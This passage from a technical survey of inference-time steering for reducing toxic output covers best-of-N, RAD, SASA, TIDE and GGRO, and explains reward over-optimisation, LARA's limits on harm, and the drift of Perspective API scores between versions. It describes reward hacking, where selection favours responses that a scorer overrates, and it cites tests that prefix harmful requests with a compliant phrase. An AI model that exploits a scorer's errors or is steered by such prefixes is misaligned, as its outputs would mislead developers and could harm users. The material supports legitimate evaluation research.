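| SASA | 2.9 hours | 3.8 GB | 3.1 hours | 17.3 GB |

RAD added about three hours and 1.2 GB of memory for both base models, as expected if the same small scorer does the same work for each. It almost doubled the running time of Llama 2 7B, although a GPT-2 Small scorer would add only 26% to the FLOPs. These runs did not reuse stored activations, so RAD's measured overhead is higher than it needs to be. SASA's overhead is surprisingly small for a method that runs the base model on every candidate. Efficient batching could explain this, or the sampling settings may have left few candidates at most steps. SASA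 used more memory than RAD on the larger model.

Stored activations also take up memory. For each token, GPT-2 Small stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each in each of its 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token text takes up 37 MB. If the program copies this for each of 20 candidates, the total is about 740 MB, four times as much as GPT-2 Large stores for the same text. The problem is hardly noticeable in the standard test because the continuations are only 20 tokens long. A single-run scorer avoids the problem because it needs only one copy.

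The scorer's weights also take up memory. At two bytes per parameter, DExperts needs about 3.1 GB for two large experts, twice as much as the base model, or 0.5 GB for two small ones. GeDi needs about 0.7 GB for its only extra model, which it runs with two different labels. GenARM needs about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter scorer.

TIDE took an average of 4.42 seconds per prompt with GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.61 for RAD. The median was 1.63 seconds, because a few difficult prompts took much longer than the rest. The GPU can generate the completions within a round together, but each round has to wait for the previous one. A slow scorer adds to the delay. At Perspective's rate of one request per second, 29 scores would take about half a minute, so operators would need a higher quota or a scorer on their own machines. The program also can't show the user any text until a completion has passed.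 The test completions were only 20 tokens long, and 29 attempts at a reply of several hundred tokens would take much more computation.

### Access to the base model

The choice of scorer also depends on what an operator can read or change in the base model:

| Method | Access to the base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Stored keys and values, and gradients through the model | A classifier trained for that model |
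| SASA | Hidden activations for each candidate, and logits | Labelled text |
| TIDE | The ability to submit embeddings in place of words | A toxicity scorer |
| RAD | Logits of the top candidates | Preferably a scorer with the same tokeniser |
| Single-run RAD, GeDi, DExperts, GenARM, FaRMA | Logits of the top candidates | A scorer with the same tokeniser |
| Best-of-N | Text only | A scorer for complete responses |

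All of these are possible with GPT-2 Large because its weights are public. When a model runs on another company's servers, the options depend on the interface. DExperts could steer GPT-3 because the interface returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. Those probabilities are enough for any method that works on logits, provided the tokenisers match.

Scorers that rate all tokens in one run must share the language model's tokeniser, because their scores refer to entries in a particular vocabulary. RAD can avoid this requirement by converting each candidate back into text, as IBM's version does.

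TIDE treats the model as a black box in that it needs no logits, hidden activations or gradients. But it can't work through an interface that accepts only written prompts, because the adjusted embeddings decode to exactly the original words. An operator with text-only access has to use best-of-N or filter the finished responses.

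## Choosing how strongly to steer

Stronger steering increases the reward and moves the text further from what the base model would write. At first, the text usually improves as its score rises. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, because every scorer overrates some responses and strong steering favours them. Best-of-N is the simplest example because N alone sets the strength.

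### How far best-of-N can move the text

Suppose we rank all of the base model's possible responses to a prompt by reward and give each one a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. The percentile of a random response is uniformly distributed, and the highest of N random percentiles has density $N u^{N-1}$. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the base probability of a response at percentile $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

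$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for rewards without ties. When several responses share a reward, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. If each response is paired with a random number that breaks ties, the formula is exact for the pair, and discarding the number cannot increase the divergence.

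| N | KL bound | Average percentile of the chosen response | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 17 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 65 |

The last column gives the β at which the ideal target distribution would reach the same average percentile if the percentile were the reward. The ideal distribution would have divergences of 0.62, 1.83 and 3.17, so best-of-N reaches these percentiles with almost the lowest divergence possible. But steering strongly this way takes a lot of computation, because quadrupling N quadruples the generation work and adds at most 1.4 to the divergence.

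Best-of-N selection also depends on how often the base model writes harmless responses. If half of its responses to a prompt are harmless, the chance that eight samples are all harmful is $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%. If only one response in 100 is harmless, the chance that 100 samples are all harmful is 37%, and reducing that chance to 1% takes 459 samples. Best-of-N can therefore find harmless responses if the base model writes them fairly often and the scorer recognises them, but it cannot help when the samples contain none.

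Lin and Zhang (2026) saw both limits in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model, harmful requests combined with the phrase "Sure, I can help with that." A separate classifier judged 54.0% of ordinary replies unsafe, and best-of-64 lowered this only to 34.3%. If every request had a 54% chance of an unsafe reply, the 64 samples for a request would almost never all be unsafe. So for many requests, either nearly all the samples were unsafe or the reward model scored an unsafe one highest. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, best-of-64 lowered the unsafe share only from 67.8% to 65.9%.

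### When the reward rises and the text gets worse

A small example shows how a scorer's mistakes come to dominate. Suppose one response in 100 is harmless and has a reward of 1. One in 1,000 is harmful, but the scorer mistakenly gives it a reward of 1.1. The rest are harmful and have a reward of 0. Best-of-N returns a harmless response when the sample contains at least one harmless response and no misscored ones, which has probability $0.999^N - 0.989^N$.

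| N | Average reward | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 57% |
| 240 | 0.95 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1.10 | 5% |

The reward column does not show that anything went wrong after N = 240. This kind of failure is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

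The proxy reward is the score the scorer returns, while the true reward measures what the developer actually wants. In one example, the proxy reward is the percentile $u$ and the true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to a maximum of 1. The best responses are at about the 92nd percentile, and those at the very top have a true reward of zero. The average true reward of best-of-N rises from 0.19 for a single sample to 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.12 at N = 256, which is worse than no selection.

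#### Is there always a single peak?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as the steering strength increases. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Over-optimisation is therefore not inevitable, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

The theorem is also too general as stated, since it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are good only between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy reward and above the 99.9th. Best-of-N then returns a good response 61% of the time at N = 3, 5% at N = 40 and 63% at N = 1,000, so the true reward has two turning points as N increases. The single-peak result does hold for best-of-N if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy reward increases. That is plausible for many scorers, but a developer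 can't assume it without checking.

#### What sets the limit

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how much a given scorer error can cost. They measure the error by $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward on the base model's own responses. The other important quantity is coverage, which describes how readily the base model writes the responses one would like to have:

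$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\dagger}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\dagger(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is the desired distribution. If this is the base model's text with all harmful responses removed, $C$ is one divided by the share of harmless responses. It equals 2 when half are harmless and 100 when one in 100 is, so a large $C$ means poor coverage.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the desired distribution's true reward by at most

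$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

The fraction $C/N$ shrinks with more samples because a good response is more likely to be among them. The square-root term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, so responses that the scorer overrates can become common after selection even if they were too rare to matter in the base model's text. The N that balances the two terms is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so a more accurate scorer justifies more samples.

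Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that relies on the scorer loses at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, so a better algorithm cannot eliminate the loss. With a typical scorer error of 0.05 ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) and one harmless response in 100 ($C = 100$), that is a loss of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scorer whose errors are scattered at random among mediocre responses would cause a smaller loss.

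#### Evidence from experiments

One of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments used 12,600 responses to each prompt, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 of that model's preferences, in some runs with noise in a quarter of the labels. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as N, the number of candidate responses, increased. When a small reward model disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best not to steer at all.

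Large, modern reward models have the same problem. Lin and Zhang used an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the top of a public ranking to select answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As N went from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

Most of this evidence comes from maths, exam questions and general helpfulness, where the true reward is easy to check. Detoxification may behave differently. As Deng and Raffel raised β to 300 for GPT-2 Large, measured toxicity kept falling, but the text became less fluent.

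### Corrections for best-of-N

One remedy is soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$ instead of always picking the top one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. N then sets the amount of computation, and β sets the steering strength. With very many samples, soft best-of-N approaches the KL target distribution. In the example with deceptive responses, it then gives harmless text up to 80% of the time, at a β of about 8.4, while ordinary best-of-N reaches at most 72%.

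Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples. For uniformly distributed rewards, its divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average reward. Adjusting the average number of samples changes the steering strength smoothly instead of in whole steps.

To find the right setting, they calibrate on responses that have both a proxy and a true score. Their program, HedgeTune, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the strength at which the slope of the true reward is zero. For best-of-N, the condition is

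$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

For the example with $u^{12}(1-u)$, the solution is $\sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$, which matches the peak at 12 or 13. Another test used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and a scorer altered to be wrong about only the top 5%. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β still achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached 50. However, calibration needs true scores, which may have to come from human raters or a slower, stronger model.

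Huang and colleagues change the target itself. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ²-divergence, which punishes large increases in probability much more heavily. The optimal distribution then multiplies base probabilities by a factor that grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\max\{0,\ \beta\,(r(x,y) - c)\}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (Their β is 1/β here.) Their algorithm, inference-time pessimism, estimates $c$ from N samples and then accepts or rejects responses with probabilities proportional to this factor.

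In the earlier example, β = 100 gives $c = 0.1$. The factor is 90 for harmless responses and 100 for deceptive ones, so the output is 90% harmless and 10% deceptive. A slightly higher reward now gives only a slight advantage, and drawing more samples does not change the proportions. But β = 10,000 is too high, because $c$ rises to 1 and only deceptive responses remain.

Huang and colleagues tested the method by drawing samples from 20,000 responses per prompt. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on grade-school maths problems, with N = 8,192 and margins of about one point:

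| Reward model | Best-of-N | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArMo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The correction prevented harm from the worst scorer and made little difference with the better ones. Replacing the scorer helped much more than changing the selection rule. The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because it used the best β for each task but kept N deliberately large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic correction, called caution. With it, accuracy on the same kind of problems kept improving as N grew.

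### A weight set by hand

Token-level methods also need a steering strength, which most developers find by trial and error. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds weighted rewards to the scores of the top k candidates, as RAD does, with a weight $w$ in place of β. In the paper's main tests, the program always chose the token with the highest total.

Khanov and colleagues tried several values of the weight $w$ with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model they had fine-tuned for helpful and harmless dialogue. The average reward rose with $w$ to a peak 19.56% higher than without steering, then declined. Responses stayed about as relevant to the prompt at weights of 0.5 and 1 but became less relevant at high weights. They chose $w = 1.5$ because it gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. Whether the program considered 10 or 40 candidates made little difference.

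The decline is surprising because the same reward model steered the text and scored the result. In ordinary over-optimisation the proxy reward keeps rising, but here it fell, so choosing the best-scoring next token led to lower-scoring complete responses. Khanov and colleagues suspect that high weights favour short-term rewards, which fits Rashid and colleagues' criticism that a reward model trained on complete responses can score unfinished ones inaccurately.

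Weights transfer poorly between experiments. Khanov and colleagues used a weight of 2 for another model family. When Lin and Zhang ran ARGS as a baseline, they chose 1.0 for dialogue and 0.5 for harmful requests and reasoning by grid search. The weights differ partly because reward models have no common scale. If one model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, the same $w$ steers twice as strongly.

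Choosing $w$ by average reward also relies on the same scorer both to steer the outputs and to evaluate them. In best-of-N, average reward keeps rising with N, so a developer who chose N this way would never stop increasing it.

### Steering only at some points

Strength can also vary within a response. Lin and Zhang's method, gradient-guided reward optimization (GGRO), leaves the base model alone while it is confident and intervenes where it is uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

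$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x,s) \log p(v \mid x,s)$$

An entropy of 1.5 corresponds to a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens. The method works as follows:

1. The base model writes a segment, always taking its most probable token, until the entropy exceeds a threshold.
2. A reward model scores the segment. Its gradient gives an estimate of which replacement for the segment's opening token would raise the reward most.
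3. The base model writes the segment again from that token, and the program repeats the procedure to obtain up to eight versions.
4. The program keeps the version with the highest reward and continues from there.

On the harmful requests with the compliant phrase, GGRO reduced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's share of unsafe replies from 54.0% to 26.2%, compared with 34.3% for best-of-64 and 43.1% for ARGS. The model refused 3.6% of harmless questions with GGRO and 6.0% without steering, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything, although best-of-64 refused only 0.4%. On the smaller Llama model, GGRO's advantage nearly disappeared, with 59.4% unsafe replies compared with 60.5% for the next best method.

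Lin and Zhang varied the threshold on 100 of the harmful requests:

| Entropy threshold | Inserted tokens, as a share of the text | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Intervening at more than about one token in ten brought almost no further benefit. Replacing the gradient with ordinary sampling at the same points raised the share of unsafe replies from 26% to 38%.

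GGRO seems less prone to over-optimisation than best-of-N. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose steadily as the number of versions per segment went from one to eight, while best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then fell. The test stopped at eight versions, so it does not show what would happen with fifty. GGRO took 367 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64, but it was slower than best-of-N on short dialogue replies, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

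GGRO also assumes that harmful output starts where the model is uncertain about the next token. That may be true of a safety-trained model that could either refuse or comply. It is less convincing for GPT-2 Large after a toxic prompt, because slurs can be among the most probable tokens, and GGRO would not intervene if the model were confident about one. Lin and Zhang tested only instruction-following models.

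Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the beginning of the response instead. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, they choose among candidate blocks, as in blockwise Controlled Decoding, but consider more candidates for the early ones, such as 6, 3, 2 and 1 for four successive blocks instead of 3 for each. Across eight models and four tasks, including two on harmlessness, this beat best-of-N with the same budget in 31 of 32 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, GPT-4.1 preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one on 89% of harmful questions, compared with 75% for best-of-N.

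However, methods that generate the same number of tokens can steer with different strength. The KL bounds for successive blocks add up, so choosing among three candidates for each of four blocks allows a divergence of up to 1.73, while best-of-3 with complete responses allows only 0.43 for the same number of tokens. Some of the advantage of choosing block by block may therefore come from stronger steering. The schedule that favours early blocks gave better results than the even schedule despite a slightly lower bound of 1.58, which supports the idea that early choices matter most.

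### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

The safest reply to almost any question is a refusal, so a developer who wants useful answers has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. Developers usually add the helpfulness and harm scores into a single reward, using a hand-picked weight. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from Chittepu and colleagues, instead derives the weight from a limit on harm.

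LARA uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harmfulness. The developer sets a limit $\tau$ on the average cost, and the aim is to maximise the KL-penalised reward without exceeding it. The solution is to steer with a combined reward:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harmful output is penalized. If it is too low, the average harm score exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the model loses more helpfulness than necessary.

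Finding λ is easy because a higher price never increases the average cost under the target distribution. The slope of that cost with respect to λ is −β times the variance of the cost, which cannot be positive. Binary search therefore works:

1. The base model writes several responses to each calibration prompt, and the two models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the program weights each response by $e^{\beta(r - \lambda c)}$ and calculates the weighted average cost.
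3. If the cost is above the limit, the program raises λ. Otherwise it lowers λ.
4. It halves the search interval each time until λ is precise enough.

If the average cost is below the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values to be safe.

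The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B with best-of-20 under progressively tighter limits. Lower costs mean less harm, and zero has no special meaning here.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

The output met every achievable limit. The last small gain in safety, a reduction in cost from −4.38 to −4.52, required a tenfold increase in λ. A limit of −5 was impossible to meet because the pool contained too few responses with such a low cost.

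#### What the guarantee covers

The calculation finds the λ at which the target distribution over complete responses meets the limit, so it suits methods that choose among complete responses. Token-level methods only approximate that distribution, so their average cost can end up above or below the limit.

The calibration does not exactly match even best-of-N. It assumes a soft preference with strength β, whereas best-of-N always takes the top response, and its strength depends on N. Chittepu and colleagues recommend an N at least as large as the number of responses per calibration prompt. The error bound in their proof that the estimated λ is close to the right one grows exponentially with β times the range of the scores, so the table above is better evidence than the proof.

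The limit applies to the average cost, so output can meet it despite rare, very harmful responses. If 99 responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −4.45, which meets a limit of −4. The costs are also the cost model's estimates of harm, and the limit holds only for prompts that resemble the calibration set.

#### Results by method

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with several steering methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. The base model was again Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored the responses for helpfulness and harm, and GPT-4o-mini rated both separately.

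| Method | Helpfulness and cost models | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | Best balance of the generation-time methods at λ = 0.6, very harmful at λ = 0 | Good balance, but almost the same at every λ |
| Controlled Decoding (CD-Q) | Most harmless token-level method, but less helpful than the base model | Best token-level method, more harmless as λ rises |
| ARGS and PARGS | More harmless than the base model, but less helpful | Poor helpfulness, more harmless as λ rises |

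Raising λ to 2.0 for best-of-20 reduced helpfulness with little further gain in harmlessness, as measured by the scoring models. The best retrained model balanced the two better than any of these methods.

GPT-4o-mini's evaluations were insensitive to λ, which is a problem for LARA. Chittepu and colleagues explain this by noting that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge whose ratings hardly separate the two qualities would not detect a trade-off between them. But part of the improvement may also appear only in scores from reward and cost models. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

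Token-level steering may have done poorly simply because the steering weight was too high. LARA sets how much harm counts relative to helpfulness, but not how strongly to steer, and Chittepu and colleagues used a weight of 2 for every token-level method. A lower weight might have preserved more helpfulness. Their ranking of PARGS and Controlled Decoding also contradicts Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, where PARGS did far better, so neither method is clearly better overall.

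### A tuning procedure

The following procedure works for both best-of-N and token-level steering. It needs a second measure of harm that was not used for steering, such as human ratings or an unrelated classifier.

1. Collect prompts that resemble real use, including provocative ones, and set some aside for a final check. Decide on the highest acceptable rate of harm and the lowest acceptable quality before looking at any results.
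2. Fix the temperature, the number of candidate tokens and the length limit. Generate a baseline without steering.
3. Try a wide range of strengths, roughly doubling β each time, or N = 4, 16 and 64. For best-of-N, generate the largest pool once and draw smaller samples from it.
4. At each strength, record the scorer's reward, the independent measure of harm, the quality of the text and the KL divergence. For token-level steering, add up $\log(\pi/p)$ over the tokens of each generated text and average the totals, with $p$ taken from the baseline.
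5. If helpfulness and harm have separate scores, find λ again at each strength, because the right price changes with N and β.
6. Choose the lowest strength that meets both requirements, try a few values around it, and confirm the choice on the prompts set aside.

If the limit on the toxic rate were 1%, for instance, Deng and Raffel's results for GPT-2 Large would support choosing β = 100, since the rate was still 1.4% at β = 50. The test set also has to be large enough to check such a limit, because the true rate could be about 1% even if none of 300 prompts produced a failure.

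The developer should stop the search when the independent measure gets worse by more than its margin of error while the reward still rises, or when quality falls below the minimum. Doubling the strength once more is a sensible way to check that the decline is real. The developer then returns to the lowest strength that met both requirements. If none did, the developer has to change the scorer or the steering method.

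## Measuring whether harmful output fell

Published scores for one steering method on one model can differ by a factor of more than two. The table shows average maximum toxicity for GPT-2 Large, alone and with DExperts, in four papers that all used Perspective:

| Paper | Unsteered | DExperts | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.527 | 0.314 | 40% |
| Deng and Raffel | 0.384 | 0.201 | 48% |
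| Yidou-Weng and colleagues | 0.385 | 0.314 | 18% |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 0.591 | 0.527 | 11% |

By coincidence, the 2026 score for DExperts equals the 2021 score for the unsteered model. A reader who compared these two scores across the papers would conclude that DExperts has no effect.

The 18% is an artefact of the same mismatch that affected Yidou-Weng and colleagues' figures for GeDi and PPLM. Their DExperts row is identical to the 2021 row, but their unsteered score is close to the one Perspective returned in 2023. They also label the unsteered model's 0.254 inconsistently, as average toxicity, maximum toxicity and a probability in different parts of the paper.

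The other three papers each used one version of Perspective to score both steered and unsteered text. Their reductions still differ because the version, prompts and sampling settings varied from paper to paper.

### One text, two scores

Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time, so the same text can get a different score a year later. Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs from the DExperts experiment in May and June 2023. (DAPT in the table is further training of GPT-2 Large on non-toxic web pages.)

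| Method | Average maximum toxicity, 2021 | 2023 | Toxic rate, 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.518 | 0.240 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.360 | 0.093 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.217 | 0.055 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.128 | 0.021 |

Average maximum toxicity fell by 28% to 37% and the toxic rate by 54% to 84%, although the text was unchanged. The toxic rate is more sensitive because it depends on a cut-off, so a continuation that scores 0.55 one year and 0.45 the next stops counting as toxic.

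Deng and Raffel kept the old scores for two retraining methods, Quark and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, because both had used Perspective's scores in training and a different version would have produced different models. That is a fair reason, but RAD's apparent match with retraining therefore depends on comparing scores from different versions of Perspective. Quark's old score was 0.196. If the 2023 version had lowered it by 36%, as it did for DExperts, Quark would have scored about 0.13, which is below RAD's 0.148 at β = 100.

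The prompts' labels changed too. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, although their counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% drop. The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

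Many of these changes were corrections. The 2020 version gave 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.78 to a question about developing an internet-connected product. By 2023 these scores had fallen to 0.01 and 0.02. Scores rose for some prompts with unusual swearwords, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89. The newer scores may well be more accurate, but they are not comparable with the older ones.

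Rescoring only the continuations creates a new mismatch, because the prompts are still grouped by their old toxicity labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic again, especially on toxic prompts. That group no longer included the harmless prompts that had lowered its average.

Recent results have this problem too. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had been running for about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. The score for UDDIA, another generation-time method, dropped from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

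### Prompts, samples and temperature

The choice of prompts matters even more than the version of the service. Saglam and Kalogerias measured unsteered GPT-2 Large on three prompt sets: BOLD, which contains sentence openings for studying social bias; AttaQ, which contains questions written to draw out harmful answers; and the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts.

| Prompts | Temperature | Samples per prompt | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate |
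|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD (23,679) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.059 | 0.014 |
| AttaQ (1,402) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.179 | 0.072 |
| Challenging (1,199) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.591 | 0.639 |
| Challenging (1,199) | 1.0 | 25 | 0.912 | 0.991 |

The same model is toxic for 1% of prompts or 99% of them, depending on the test.

Taking more samples raises both measures, but by less at a low temperature, where most samples follow the model's highest-probability continuation and three of them may be nearly identical. The last two rows of the table differ in both temperature and number of samples, so they do not show how much each affected the results.

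### The 2026 re-run

Saglam and Kalogerias reran all the methods and scored the new text themselves rather than copying scores. They used the 1,199 challenging prompts, three continuations of 20 tokens each and a temperature of 0.1. The methods included DeStein and Toxification Reversal, which both shift the model's activations along a direction found by comparing toxic and non-toxic text.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Mean toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
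|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 0.495 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.460 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.271 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 0.122 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 | 0.482 | 0.624 | 4.18 |
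| SASA, β = 75 | 0.587 | 0.488 | 0.630 | 4.20 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 0.481 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

RAD's success on these prompts is good evidence for steering because the earlier tests used milder prompts. DeStein had the lowest average maximum toxicity, but RAD at β = 100 had a lower toxic rate and more fluent text. GeDi did worse than RAD at β = 100 on every measure.

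The perplexities need careful interpretation because the low temperature reduces them and the re-run did not measure diversity, for example with distinct-n. They also depend on the reference model. Saglam and Kalogerias used a larger model from the same family as each base model, and by that measure Llama 3.1 8B's output was more fluent than Qwen3 4B's, with a perplexity of 3.54 compared with 4.28. With a larger Qwen model as the reference for both, the order reversed, with 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen3.

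#### Why SASA stopped working

SASA scores candidate tokens using the base model's own activations. It beat RAD on challenging prompts in Ko and colleagues' test with Llama 2 7B, but had almost no effect in the re-run. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on one token, and SASA's adjustments are too small to change that.

Suppose a toxic token leads a harmless one by 1 logit. At a temperature of 1, the toxic token has a probability of 73%, and adding a bonus of 2 to the harmless token's logit lowers this to 27%. If the program divides the logits by a temperature of 0.1 before adding the bonus, the lead grows to 10, and the toxic token still has a probability of 99.97% after the same bonus.

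RAD worked at the same temperature, so steering can work there. The results likely differ because SASA divides a total bonus of β among the candidates, while in RAD with β = 100, a reward difference of 0.2 becomes a logit difference of 20.

Two other results support this explanation. At a temperature of 1.0, with 25 samples, SASA at β = 100 lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448, not far from RAD's 0.366. With the Gemma 2 2B model at a temperature of 0.1, SASA began to work at β = 300, where toxicity fell from 0.547 to 0.397. So the re-run shows that SASA needs different settings at low temperature, not that it is useless. DExperts may have the same problem, since its perplexity also barely changed.

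### When one score both steers and grades

TIDE adjusts the prompt's embeddings until Perspective scores the completion below 0.5. The toxic rate measures how often completions score above 0.5 on Perspective, so the stopping rule should bring it close to zero. The remaining 0.003, about four prompts, is presumably from cases where ten rounds were not enough.

Using the same scorer to filter completions and to measure toxicity can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 95% of the completions for a provocative prompt are harmful, and the scorer misses one harmful completion in ten but never flags a harmless one. Of every 1,000 completions, 50 harmless and 95 harmful ones would pass. A program that retried until a completion passed would return harmful text 66% of the time, but the scorer would rate all of its output harmless.

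Saglam and Kalogerias tested for this by grading the same completions with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. They compared TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity:

| GPT-2 Large | TIDE | RAD, β = 50 | TIDE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.156 | 0.209 | 25% |
| Detoxify | 0.114 | 0.121 | 6% |

Most of TIDE's lead over RAD disappeared under Detoxify. But Detoxify is not neutral either. Hartmann and colleagues note that its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, and RAD's scorer was trained on one of those datasets, so Detoxify may favour RAD. The result also varied by model. With Qwen3 4B, TIDE's lead was larger under Detoxify than under Perspective.

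Other methods overlap to different degrees with Perspective, their grader. PPO and Quark trained directly on Perspective's scores. LTLA's toxicity classifier learned from data that Perspective had scored, and DAPT trained on web pages that Perspective had rated least toxic. The overlap is weaker for DExperts, because Liu and colleagues trained its two models on comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, had collected those labels, and Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that relied on Perspective's own labels.

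Human ratings provide a more independent check. Liu and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations for 120 non-toxic prompts. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 Large 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The toxic rate fell much further, from 52% to 13%, but it is based on the worst of 25 continuations. Each rater saw only one random continuation from each model, and most of these were harmless.

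### What a Perspective score leaves out

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers and found that 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. They conclude that the service was never suitable for such a central role.

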